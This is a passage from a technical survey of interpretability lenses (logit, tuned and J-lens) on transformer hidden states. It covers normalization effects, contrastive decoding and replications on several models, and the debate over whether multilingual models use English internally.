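The pre-LN design permits this growth because it leaves the stream unnormalized. An update of length 5 can turn a state of length 100 by about 3 degrees, but a state of length 400 by less than 1 degree. Later layers must therefore add longer vectors to have the same influence. In GPT-2 XL, the attention weights grow with depth at about the same rate as the states, which suggests that much of the growth is learned. This may be because adding vectors long enough to outweigh old content is easier than deleting it. To delete a vector $v$, a layer has to add $-v$, but the normalized copy it receives doesn't show how long $v$ is in the unnormalized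 state.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Peri-LN*, trained models of up to 3.2 billion parameters with three placements of the normalization. With $F$ for an attention or MLP block, the updates are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{post-LN:}\quad & h' = \mathrm{norm}(h + F(h)),\\
\text{pre-LN:}\quad & h' = h + F(\mathrm{norm}(h)),\\
\text{peri-LN:}\quad & h' = h + \mathrm{norm}(F(\mathrm{norm}(h))).
\end{aligned}$$

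Under post-LN, the variance of the states stayed roughly constant with depth. Under pre-LN, it grew about linearly in untrained models and exponentially in trained ones. Peri-LN, which Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 use, kept the growth close to linear. Kan and colleagues derived matching upper limits on the average size of a coordinate. For pre-LN with weight decay, the limit rises exponentially with the number of layers, and for peri-LN it rises linearly, at a rate set by the learned gains and biases. A pre-LN model whose states shrink doesn't contradict these limits.

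### Why overall length cancels

Let $m$ be the mean of the squared coordinates of $h$, and $\varepsilon$ the tiny constant in the denominator. For any positive factor $a$, RMSNorm without a bias gives

$$\mathrm{norm}(ah) = \frac{\Gamma\, a h}{\sqrt{a^2 m+\varepsilon}} = \frac{\Gamma h}{\sqrt{m+\varepsilon/a^2}}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, $a$ cancels out. Otherwise, scaling the state by $a$ multiplies all logits by the same positive factor, which can't reorder them. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, doubling a state changes the logits by less than 0.001 per cent if its RMS is 1, and by 3.6 per cent if its RMS is 0.01. In models whose final normalization has a bias, the factor doesn't apply to the bias, so the order could change slightly for states this short.

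The J-lens has the same property, because multiplying $h$ by $a$ also multiplies $J_\ell h$ by $a$. The tuned lens doesn't, because of its learned constant. Ignoring $\varepsilon$,

$$\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell\, a h + b_\ell) = \mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h + b_\ell/a).$$

The constant therefore affects the readout less the longer a state is. Growth from layer to layer is not a problem, since each layer has its own translator, but the constant barely corrects a state that is much longer than others in its layer.

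*JLence*, an open reproduction of the J-lens, describes a logit-lens failure that hidden-state length can't explain. When Gemma-2-9B was asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the logit lens ranked "Paris" between 4,000th and 150,000th in the middle layers. The J-lens ranked it first by layer 25, six layers before the logit lens did. Both lenses apply the same final normalization, so the difference must come from the directions they use.

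### What normalization leaves behind

Normalization removes a factor common to all coordinates, but it can't undo the growth of one coordinate relative to the rest. Suppose a model's states have four coordinates, and its token vectors are (3, 0, 0, 0) for "harbour" and (0, 3, 0, 0) for "ticket". The table shows three states, first with a gain of 1 on every coordinate and then with a gain of 2 on the second coordinate.

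| State | RMS | Logit of "harbour" | Logit of "ticket" | Top word | Top word with gain of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1, 1) | 3 | 5.00 | 3.00 | harbour, 88% | ticket, 73% |
| (50, 30, 10, 10) | 30 | 5.00 | 3.00 | harbour, 88% | ticket, 73% |
| (5, 3, 1, 17) | 9 | 1.67 | 1.00 | harbour, 66% | ticket, 58% |

The second state is ten times as long as the first, and its readout is identical. In the third state, only the last coordinate has grown. Both words' vectors are zero in that coordinate, so the words stay in the same order, but their logits are a third as large and the readout looks much less confident.

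If the vector for "ticket" were (0, 3, 0, 0.5), the growth would also change the order. With a gain of 1, "harbour" would score higher in the first state (5.00 against 3.17), but "ticket" would score higher in the third (1.94 against 1.67).

The gain causes a separate problem, whatever the length of the hidden state. The model learns the gain for the last layer, where doubling the second coordinate may make up for that coordinate being small. If the coordinate is already large at layer 10, it needs no such correction, and doubling it there puts "ticket" first.

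### Comparing confidence across layers

Models appear to use the effect in the table's third row to control their confidence. Some units in the last MLP layer, known as confidence neurons, have large output weights but change all logits by nearly the same amount. Their outputs lengthen the hidden state, so the final normalization shrinks the differences between logits.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a fixed linear step and fine-tuned the model. Fixing any of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value made predictions worse in the original GPT-2 Medium, but doing so had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, with the average entropy of its output, a measure of how widely probability spreads over the vocabulary, falling from 2.86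 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the confidence neurons is only part of the reason.

This affects how to interpret entropy changes near the end of a network. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, applied the logit lens after every layer of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. They found that entropy rose in the final layers of some Pythia models, and suggest that these layers reduce overconfidence. That is plausible, but entropy can rise without any new candidate words. An earlier readout can also look too confident just because the last layer hasn't yet adjusted the scale.

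Comparing ranks avoids the problem, since sharpness doesn't affect them. To compare probabilities, a researcher could divide each layer's logits by a constant chosen to give every layer the same average entropy. This removes average differences in sharpness between layers, but not differences between individual texts.

Some models transform the logits that the output matrix produces. Gemma 2 replaces each logit $s$ with $30\tanh(s/30)$, which preserves their order but turns logits of 30 and 60 into about 23 and 29. A lens that leaves out this step exaggerates the model's confidence. *JLence* checks for such mistakes by requiring the lens to reproduce the model's own logits exactly when applied to the last hidden state.

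### Distance favours short vectors for short states

Euclidean nearest-token reading has no such protection. The squared distance from a state to a token vector is

$$\|h-u_w\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,h\cdot u_w + \|u_w\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every token. If $h$ has length $a$ and direction $\hat h$, the nearest token is therefore the one with the largest value of

$$a\,\hat h\cdot u_w - \tfrac12\|u_w\|^2.$$

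When $a$ is close to zero, the second term determines the ranking, so the token with the shortest vector ranks first. As $a$ becomes very large, the first term dominates and the order approaches the dot-product ranking.

In the earlier toy vocabulary of "boat" (4, 4, −2), "salt" (1, 1, 0) and "sea" (2, 1, 2), the token nearest to a state in the direction (2, 2, 1) depends on the state's length. It is "salt" up to a length of 2.6, "sea" from there to 6.75, and "boat" beyond that. At GPT-2 XL's growth rate, a state could go from "salt" to "boat" in about 22 layers without changing direction. A researcher reading the labels could easily mistake this for a change of topic. Scaling all states to the same length prevents these changes, but the labels then depend on the length chosen.

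### Reading one component at a time

Applying the final normalization to the output of a single attention head or MLP layer by itself, before multiplying by the output matrix, can make a negligible contribution to a prediction look decisive. Suppose a component has added 0.03 to the second coordinate of the state (5, 3, 1, 17), and the output weight for "ticket" on that coordinate is 3. The full state has an RMS of 9, so the component adds $3\times0.03/9 = 0.01$ to the logit of "ticket". Normalized by itself, (0, 0.03, 0, 0) becomes (0, 2, 0, 0), and the component appears to add 6.

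The usual remedy is to divide every component's output by the RMS of the full state. The contributions then add up to the final logit, provided that any normalization bias is counted only once. But this treats the RMS as a constant, even though every component affects it. If a component supplied 16 of the 17 in the last coordinate, its calculated contribution to both words' logits would be zero. Yet removing it would raise the logit for "harbour" from 1.67 to 5 and triple its lead over "ticket".

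Baroni and colleagues tested every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They compared each head's estimated contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final state. The average error in the estimate was 49 per cent of the average effect. The error was zero in the version without LayerNorm, because the last step in that version is linear.

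Even with the correct scale, the scores ignore what later layers do with a component's output. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the scores towards heads near the end of the network. As a check, they replaced activations and measured the effect on the answer. The ten most important heads by this measure were again mostly in the upper layers, but only two of them in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also among the ten found by scoring.

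### The first position

The hidden state at the first position can be hundreds of times longer than the states at other positions. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) measures this ratio in sixteen models and reports its highest value over all layers.

| Model | Highest ratio | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 310 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 203 | 2 |
| Pythia-410M | 42 | 9 |
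| Gemma-3-12B | 11 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.4 | 7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1.5 | 1 |

In models with massive activations, the extra length is concentrated in very few coordinates, which then dominate the readout. The extra length wouldn't matter if it were spread evenly over the coordinates. The state may also contain little information about the text. Llama's tokenizer puts the same start marker at the first position of every text, and that position can't receive information from later ones, so its state is always the same and no lens can extract anything about the text from it.

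The first position can also distort readouts at other positions when a correction relies on an average state. In a passage of 300 tokens, a state 310 times as long as the others outweighs all of them together in a plain average. Gahtan and colleagues found that Gemma-3-12B looked like an exception among the sixteen models on a measure of similarity between layers, but not after they scaled every state to the same length before averaging. A layer mean used to correct a lens should likewise be computed from normalized states, preferably without the first position.

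### A practical test: decoding by contrasting layers

DoLa, short for decoding by contrasting layers, relies on comparing probabilities across depth. Chuang and colleagues designed it to make models more factual, on the hypothesis that later layers raise the probability of correct answers, though not always enough to put them first. At each step, DoLa reads a set of earlier layers with the logit lens and picks the layer $P$ whose distribution $q_P$ differs most from the final one, $q_L$. It then scores each token $w$ by

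$$\log\frac{q_L(w)}{q_P(w)},$$

leaving out tokens to which the last layer gives too little probability. A token that becomes likely late thus gains on one that was already likely earlier.

For a correct token $c$ and an incorrect token $i$, the softmax denominators cancel, and the lead of $c$ becomes

$$\big(s^L_c-s^L_i\big)-\big(s^P_c-s^P_i\big),$$

where $s^L$ and $s^P$ are the logits at the two layers. Suppose the correct token leads by 1 at the last layer and by 0.8 at the earlier one. It still wins, by 0.2. If the earlier readout were twice as sharp, with every word in the same order, its lead there would be 1.6 and the incorrect token would win by 0.6. Sharpness can't reorder the words in a single layer's list, but it can decide the outcome when a method subtracts one layer's scores from another's.

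*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, most of which the original work had not covered. The benchmarks were TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and the news section of FACTOR, in which a model must prefer a true completion to false ones. For each model, the researchers tried four ranges of layers and then six thresholds for excluding tokens, and reported the best result. The table gives accuracy in per cent, without and with DoLa.

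| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

Only the first Llama model, from the family used in the original work, improved clearly on both benchmarks. Part of its published gain came from how Chuang and colleagues calculated the scores. They treated the contrast scores as log-probabilities without applying softmax, which can favour or penalize an answer for its number of tokens. On a TruthfulQA measure of how much probability goes to correct answers, Llama 7B's reported score rose from 0.41 to 0.64, but with softmax it rose only to 0.52.

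Da Silva and colleagues attribute the failures to the assumption that factual knowledge develops gradually across layers. In their plots, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers were both low and then rose sharply at the same layer, so the earlier layers gave little information about which answer was right. This can't be the whole explanation, because they describe the same pattern in Llama 7B and Pythia, the two models that improved on TruthfulQA.

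Geometry probably contributes, but it's hard to tell how much. Because of representational drift, the logit lens may give both answers a low early probability even if the state distinguishes them. The scale of the states could matter too. Da Silva and colleagues write the logit lens as the state times the output matrix, without final normalization. If DoLa's calculations follow that formula, short early states produce nearly equal logits for all tokens. Dividing by this flat distribution would leave the model's original preferences unchanged. That would explain why, in four of the ten models, all three TruthfulQA measures were the same to two decimal places with and without DoLa. An early layer with no useful information could produce the same result, and the experiments don't separate the two explanations. Repeating the contrast with normalized states, a trained translation and matched entropy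 would show how much of the failure comes from the readout.

### Other normalization layouts and residual designs

Post-LN keeps the length of the states nearly constant, but it makes the logit lens harder to justify. Every normalization rescales the whole stream, so the last state is no longer a plain sum of updates. If each of 24 normalizations has a gain of 0.9 on some coordinate, an early layer's update to that coordinate shrinks to 8 per cent of its size relative to a coordinate with a gain of 1. The logit lens applies only the final normalization to an early state, so it omits most of this rescaling. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) therefore extends the logit lens to account for the omitted normalizations in a chess-playing network with post-LN.

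Peri-LN preserves the sum and limits the size of each update, which should help with unusually long states. In the table of first-position ratios, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 have far lower values than Llama and Mistral, but these models differ in many other ways. In a more controlled comparison, Gahtan and colleagues trained small versions of Gemma 3, with 270 million parameters, with and without the usual normalization of block outputs. The highest ratio was about 1.5 with normalization and 5.5 without it. These models were trained only on a short stream of text, so the size of the effect in a finished model is uncertain. Peri-LN also doesn't remove the need for translation, since the logit lens still missed "Paris" in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B, which uses Peri-LN.

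Hyper-connections change the problem more fundamentally by replacing the single residual stream with several parallel ones. At each layer, the model combines the $n$ streams into one input for the block, spreads the output back over them and mixes the streams with one another. With the streams as the rows of a matrix $X_\ell$,

$$X_{\ell+1} = H^{\mathrm{res}}X_\ell + (H^{\mathrm{post}})^\top F(H^{\mathrm{pre}}X_\ell).$$

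In manifold-constrained hyper-connections, described in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026), the mixing matrix $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ has no negative entries, and each of its rows and columns sums to one. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and don't apply directly to models with several.

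Under the constraint, the sum of the streams behaves like an ordinary residual stream. The columns of $H^{\mathrm{res}}$ sum to one, so mixing the streams doesn't change their sum, and each layer only adds a multiple of its block's output to it. The additive argument for the logit lens therefore applies to this sum if the model predicts from the sum or average of its streams, but it no longer holds exactly if the model weights the streams differently at the end.

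Reading each stream separately risks the same error as normalizing one component by itself. If two streams hold (9, 0) and (0, 1), their sum is (9, 1), which mostly points along the first coordinate, but normalizing them separately makes them look equally strong. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the logit lens to every stream and also disables the streams one at a time, because streams with similar contents can differ in their effect on the output. Each stream's effect varied with the prompt, so combining the separate word lists with fixed weights would not solve the problem.

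## What counts as a correct readout

Nobody has an independent record of what a middle layer contains, so researchers have to check a lens's word list indirectly. They test whether the list agrees with the model's final prediction, whether it includes a concept the model must have computed to reach its answer, or whether changing the hidden state along the directions the lens reads changes the answer in the way the words imply. The same lens can rank first on one of these tests and last on another.

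### How the standards come apart

Suppose a model is asked for the colour of a planet, and two coordinates of a middle-layer state both equal 1 whenever the planet is Mars. Later layers use the first coordinate to produce "red" and ignore the second. A lens that scores "red" by the first coordinate agrees with the output but never shows "Mars". A lens that scores "Mars" by the second coordinate recovers the planet, but erasing that coordinate doesn't change the answer. A lens that scores "Mars" by the first coordinate also recovers the planet, and erasing that coordinate stops the model from answering "red". However, this lens disagrees with the output, because its top word is "Mars" when the model is about to output "red".

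Geometry can inflate a readout's score on every standard. A list of common words chosen without regard to the text still gets a partial score for agreement. Recovery tests usually count hits but not false alarms, so a lens that ranked "Mars" first on every astronomy question would get a perfect score on the questions about Mars. Erasing the lens's vector for "Mars" can also change the output simply by damaging the hidden state, if it removes part of the direction that all states share.

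Swapping two concepts is a stricter causal test than erasing one. Take the lens vectors $v_s$ for the concept in the state and $v_t$ for its replacement, find the coefficients $c_s$ and $c_t$ with which they best fit the state, and exchange the coefficients. The state then changes by

$$(c_t-c_s)\,v_s + (c_s-c_t)\,v_t = (c_s-c_t)(v_t-v_s).$$

Any component the two vectors share cancels. The test also predicts a specific new answer. If the question asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6, and a model that was merely damaged would be unlikely to answer 6.

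### The comparison on Claude models

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the J-lens, the logit lens and the tuned lens by all three standards on models from Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multihop questions (which need an unstated intermediate fact), associations, multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. In each prompt the model has to compute a known concept that neither appears in the input nor is the next token. Every concept is a single-token word, and the researchers looked for it at one chosen position.

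They count a concept as recovered at $k$ if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of concepts recovered. To get a single number, they plot pass@k against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the concept first scores 1. If $r$ is a concept's best rank at any layer and $K$ is the largest $k$, that concept contributes approximately

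$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\log r}{\log K}\right).$$

With $K=100$, a concept ranked first contributes 1, and one ranked tenth contributes 0.5.

Counting a hit at any layer makes the test lenient at high $k$. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a random list would contain the concept in its top 1,000 only 1 per cent of the time, but at least one of 25 independent random lists, one for each layer the researchers report, would do so 22 per cent of the time. At $k=10$ that chance falls to 0.25 per cent, so a hit in the top 10 is much stronger evidence than one in the top 1,000.

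| Test | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering the concept | Best on all six sets | Close on multihop and association, well behind on the rest | Behind both; almost nothing on association and poetry |
| Output change when its direction is erased (multihop) | About twice that of the others | About half that of the J-lens | About half that of the J-lens |
| Swaps that produce the implied answer | Most | Substantially fewer | Substantially fewer |
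| Agreement with the next-token prediction | Worst | Better than the J-lens at most depths | Best at every depth |

The tuned lens fails almost completely on the association and poetry sets, which is consistent with its tendency to predict the model's output too early. At the positions tested in those sets, the next token is a full stop or a line break. The J-lens, by contrast, predicts the output poorly, which Gurnee and colleagues consider desirable.

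The erasure result needs caution because the researchers set the component to zero instead of its average, which could also remove part of the shared direction. The swap results are harder to explain this way. The researchers tested J-lens swaps on 50 multihop questions, drawing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

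A swap could still succeed for the wrong reason if the vector for "spider" already contained some of "8". Gurnee and colleagues therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it computes the answer.

The researchers also built a representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging states over prompts that imply it and subtracting the average over all the concepts. They split this vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61 per cent of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 per cent, and on 6 per cent when the researchers held the J-lens coordinates fixed.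 The lens therefore does well on these questions by the causal standard, although it can express only a small part of the vector.

A word can also be a correct readout without affecting the task. In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read eight short passages that never named the language they were written in. It had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. The language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed the famous author the model named from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

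*JLence* could not reproduce this selectivity in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the same kind of swap changed the language the model named, but also made it continue the text in French. Whether a direction counts as causally relevant can therefore depend on the task and the model.

### Where the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on ordinary text. The J-lens directions move closer to the logit-lens directions well before the two lenses' word lists match.

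| Depth in Sonnet 4.5 | Token directions | Word lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | J-lens nearly at right angles to the other two | Almost no shared top tokens between any two lenses |
| About 38–58% | Cosine between J-lens and logit lens rises to about 0.7 | Top tokens still rarely match, though the J-lens begins to recover concepts |
| About 62–92% | All three sets broadly similar | J-lens and logit lens converge; the tuned lens stays apart |
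| Last few layers | Cosines approach 1 | All three show the next token |

A cosine of 0.7 is weaker agreement than it may seem, because if two unit vectors have this cosine, the part of each perpendicular to the other has length 0.71, slightly more than the part parallel to it. Since hidden states have a large common component, even a modest difference in how the token directions align with it can give the two lenses different per-token offsets, and so different top words.

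### Replications on smaller models

A replication posted in 2026 compared the J-lens with the logit lens by the median rank each gave the model's own top next token over 60 prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. At the remaining layer, the post gives a rank of 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which would be another narrow loss. In GPT-2 small, the J-lens's median rank was in the thousands at early layers, while the logit lens's stayed between 1 and 43 at all layers tested. The code reproduced the logit lens exactly when the Jacobian matrix was the identity, and its derivatives matched the effect of small test changes, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result.

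The Claude comparison would lead one to expect the J-lens to lose on next-token agreement. The second test is a bigger problem for the J-lens because it scored the words that actually came later in the text. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens trailed by 8 to 9 nats at each of five later positions, so it typically gave those words a few thousand times less probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from 5.0 nats at the nearest position to 7.3 at the farthest. Some of this gap could come from the scale of the logits, but that scale could not explain why the J-lens also lost by rank.

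The author then checked whether the bias of the final normalization, which favours common words, was driving the scores in GPT-2 small. At the earliest layer, subtracting the bias worsened the median rank of the correct token from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. A random ordering of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would put the correct one at about 25,000, so the J-lens did worse than chance without the bias, and nearly all of its original performance at that layer had come from the preference for common words. With the bias removed, the J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

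The result seemed to reverse in a variant that kept only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in each J-lens matrix, where the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. But its top five tokens were all filler such as commas and spaces, and just nine different tokens ranked first across the 60 prompts. The surviving entries belonged mostly to two of GPT-2's known outlier dimensions. The lens had scored better with tokens unrelated to the text, which was clear only from reading them.

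These results are limited because the two models have only 124 million and 355 million parameters, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and neither test covers intermediate concepts. The author, a self-described beginner, fitted the lens on 30 sequences. The small sample is probably not the main problem, since refitting on 150 sequences changed little and the J-lens beat both rivals on Sonnet 4.5 when fitted on as few as ten. The choice of positions mattered more, as leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence improved the average median rank in early layers from 8,320 to 408, though the J-lens still lost everywhere.

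Even on next-token agreement, the J-lens can beat the logit lens in somewhat larger models. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B. But at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B, the J-lens's top token matched the model's own choice 10.7 per cent of the time, against 2.7 per cent for the logit lens. The J-lens also led in the middle layers of Gemma-2-9B. So although it came last on this standard in Sonnet 4.5, it does not always do so. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) ran both lenses under the same conditions on Minerva-7B. In the late intermediate layers, the J-lens found more of the content that the model did not output. The paper's causal test was unreliable because it used only 25 prompts, 18 of them from one category.

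The closest counterpart to the Claude comparison is Neel Nanda's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*. Nanda and two junior researchers rewrote the six prompt sets to suit a weaker model. They used the logit lens, the Chinese token for the same concept, and the final answer as baselines.

| Prompt set | Outcome on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Multilingual | Replicated for both reading and swapping |
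| Typo | Replicated |
| Association | Poor scores, but related words ranked well on inspection |
| Multihop | Weak effect; swapping the answer worked better throughout |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda counts association as a success because the test accepted only one correct word for each prompt. The multihop result is harder to count as a success. The questions may have been too easy because they used linearly related pairs, such as France and Paris. "Paris" might be close to "France" plus a general direction for capital cities, in which case swapping the countries would also swap the capitals and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. The failures on poetry and arithmetic could come from the model or from mistakes in the setup. Nanda still concludes that the core claims hold on Qwen, but the evidence for an advantage over the logit lens is clearly weaker there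 than on Claude.

The two replications also average ranks differently, which can change which lens scores better. Nanda's team used the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of $1/r$. Suppose one lens ranks the right concept first on half the prompts and 10,000th on the other half, while another always ranks it tenth. The first lens scores better on the harmonic mean (about 2 against 10), but the second scores better on the ordinary mean (10 against about 5,000). A researcher who wants occasional strong leads may prefer the first lens, but it would be a poor choice for a monitor that must not miss anything.

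### Do multilingual models work in English?

English words often appear in the middle layers when a model reads and writes other languages. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-2 to translate words such as the French "fleur" into Chinese. They chose Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so that they could compare the two directly with the logit lens. Neither word had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of "flower" then rose sharply, and 花 overtook it only near the end. The same happened when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese sentence, and in all three sizes of Llama-2. About 90 per cent of the model's training text was English.

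It would be easy to conclude that the model translates into English and then out of it. Wendler and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion, partly from a measure they call token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{average over tokens of } \cos^2(h,u_w)}{\text{average over token pairs of } \cos^2(u_w,u_{w'})}.$$

$E$ measures how closely a state lines up with the token vectors, relative to how closely those vectors line up with one another. In the 80-layer Llama-2-70B, $E$ stayed near 20 per cent until about layer 70, then rose to 30 per cent as Chinese replaced English at the top of the readout. Even while "flower" ranked first, most of the state pointed in directions that matter little for the next token. The researchers suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. On this view, the model's concepts are biased towards English,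 but the model doesn't use English vocabulary as an intermediate step.

Token energy is also sensitive to a direction that the token embeddings share. The earlier vocabulary was "tiger" (4, 3, 0), "violin" (4, −3, 0), "rust" (4, 0, 1) and "moss" (4, 0, −1). The state (1, 0, 0) gives every token a logit of 4, so it doesn't favor any of them, yet its energy is 110 per cent. The state (0, 1, 0) separates "tiger" from "violin" by 6 logits, but its energy is only 52 per cent. Subtracting the mean token embedding before computing the cosines would show whether low energy in Llama-2 means that the state holds little information about words.

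The choice of lens changes how much English appears. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied three methods to the same hidden states. The plain logit lens gave the most probability to English. The tuned lens gave more to the languages of the task, and so did a statistical model that assigns each state to the language whose typical states it most resembles. These results don't refute Wendler and colleagues, who avoided the tuned lens because its training would remove any detour through English. The statistical model is also biased, because the researchers fitted it to states from text in each input language. They acknowledge that without a known right answer they can't say which method is correct. English also appeared less in the more multilingual models, which suggests that training data accounts for at least part of the effect.

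### Causal evidence on the language question

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) used causal tracing, which shows where a hidden state matters to the answer, and located facts about cities in similar layers whatever the language of the question. This result held in four large models. It supports the view that languages share storage for facts, but not that the facts are stored in English. The paper also blended hidden states from prompts in two languages, and all the models were then most likely to answer in English, as if it were the default when the language signal is mixed.

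In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) separated the language signal from the meaning. They ran Gemma 3 4B on two translation tasks with the same content, one it did well and one it did badly. They copied the state at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. As controls, they used a state from an unrelated sentence and the average state over all sentences, neither of which can supply the right content.

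When the good run's target language was English, copying its state at layers 15 and 16 of 34 switched the output to English. A state from an unrelated sentence worked as well as one from the matching sentence, so the signal did not depend on the content. The matching state did not do better until layer 17. A reading-comprehension test identified the same layer, where copying the matching state raised accuracy from 22 to 71 per cent while the controls stayed at chance. A specific target language other than English was not determined until around layer 24. The order was the same in a Qwen and a Llama model, and the logit lens also showed it.

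The switch at layers 15 and 16 doesn't by itself prove that English is the default, because the donor prompts in the first test asked for English. The late appearance of other target languages is better evidence. Either way, an English signal that carries no content cannot be an English translation of the sentence.

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", and the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in intermediate layers. When they replaced the directions for these words with those for "long" and "longer", the model's Chinese answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). This is direct evidence that the English directions affected the answer. But the vectors for "big" and 大 may overlap considerably, so the swap could have worked through what they have in common.

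Gurgurov and colleagues found romanized fragments with the logit lens and treated them as evidence of what could be decoded. They then tested separately which parts of Llama-3.1-8B control the script of its output. Copying the activity of five attention heads from a run in Devanagari switched Hindi output from Latin letters to Devanagari in 36 per cent of cases when they copied it only at the first token, and in every case when they kept copying it at later tokens. This shows that these heads control the script, but not that the model had to compute the romanized word first.

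### Longer vectors and the controls that would help

Nanda suggests a more mundane explanation for the English words. The vectors for a word in two languages probably point in similar directions, and the English vectors may be longer because English tokens are more common. Longer vectors produce logits that vary more, so their tokens are more likely to appear in a list of top tokens.

The effect could be substantial. In Llama-2-70B, token vectors have an average length of 1.52 and a standard deviation of 0.23, or about 15 per cent of the average. If the logits of unrelated tokens follow a normal distribution, about one in 32,000, the size of Llama-2's vocabulary, exceeds its mean by four standard deviations. A token whose vector is 15 per cent longer than average exceeds the same threshold about eight times as often. Length would also affect which of two words for the same concept ranks higher.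 If 花 has a logit of 15, a vector for "flower" at the same angle but 15 per cent longer gets 17.25, which makes it more than nine times as probable. The order of events doesn't rule this out, because neither word can rise in probability before the concept appears, and "flower" would then lead until later layers add the target language.

The weak point is the assumption that common tokens have longer vectors, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found the reverse in GPT-2 small. If Llama-2 were similar, vector length would put English tokens at a disadvantage. The average length across Llama-2's whole vocabulary doesn't show whether this is so, but comparing the lengths of the matched English and Chinese tokens would take only minutes.

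On present evidence, language models most likely represent concepts in a form that is largely shared between languages, and closer to English in models trained mostly on English. The evidence that models literally pass through English words as an intermediate step is weaker. A few controls could distinguish both accounts from the effect of vector length.

| Control | Length alone | Shared concepts that lean towards English | English words as a step |
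|---|---|---|---|
| Centre the token vectors, then scale them to one length | English lead disappears | English lead remains | English lead remains |
| Swap only the part of the English vector at right angles to its Chinese equivalent | Meaning of the answer stays the same | Meaning mostly stays the same | Meaning changes |
| Translate between two other languages a word whose English equivalent is ambiguous | No extra confusion | Little extra confusion | Confusion between the English senses |

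Fixed offsets need a separate control that compares the gap between the logits of "flower" and 花 on this prompt with the gap on unrelated prompts. The swap also needs a comparison with random vectors of the same length, to rule out damage as the cause of the change in meaning.

Ambiguous English words would give the most direct test of whether a model translating from French to Chinese passes through English. English uses "spring" for both a metal coil ("ressort" in French) and the season ("printemps"). If the model passed through the English word, it should sometimes translate "ressort" into the Chinese word for the season, and swapping out the English vector for "spring" should affect both French words in the same way. A model that works with concepts should keep the two meanings separate, even if "spring" is the logit lens's top token for both.

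## What the distortions mean for monitoring a model

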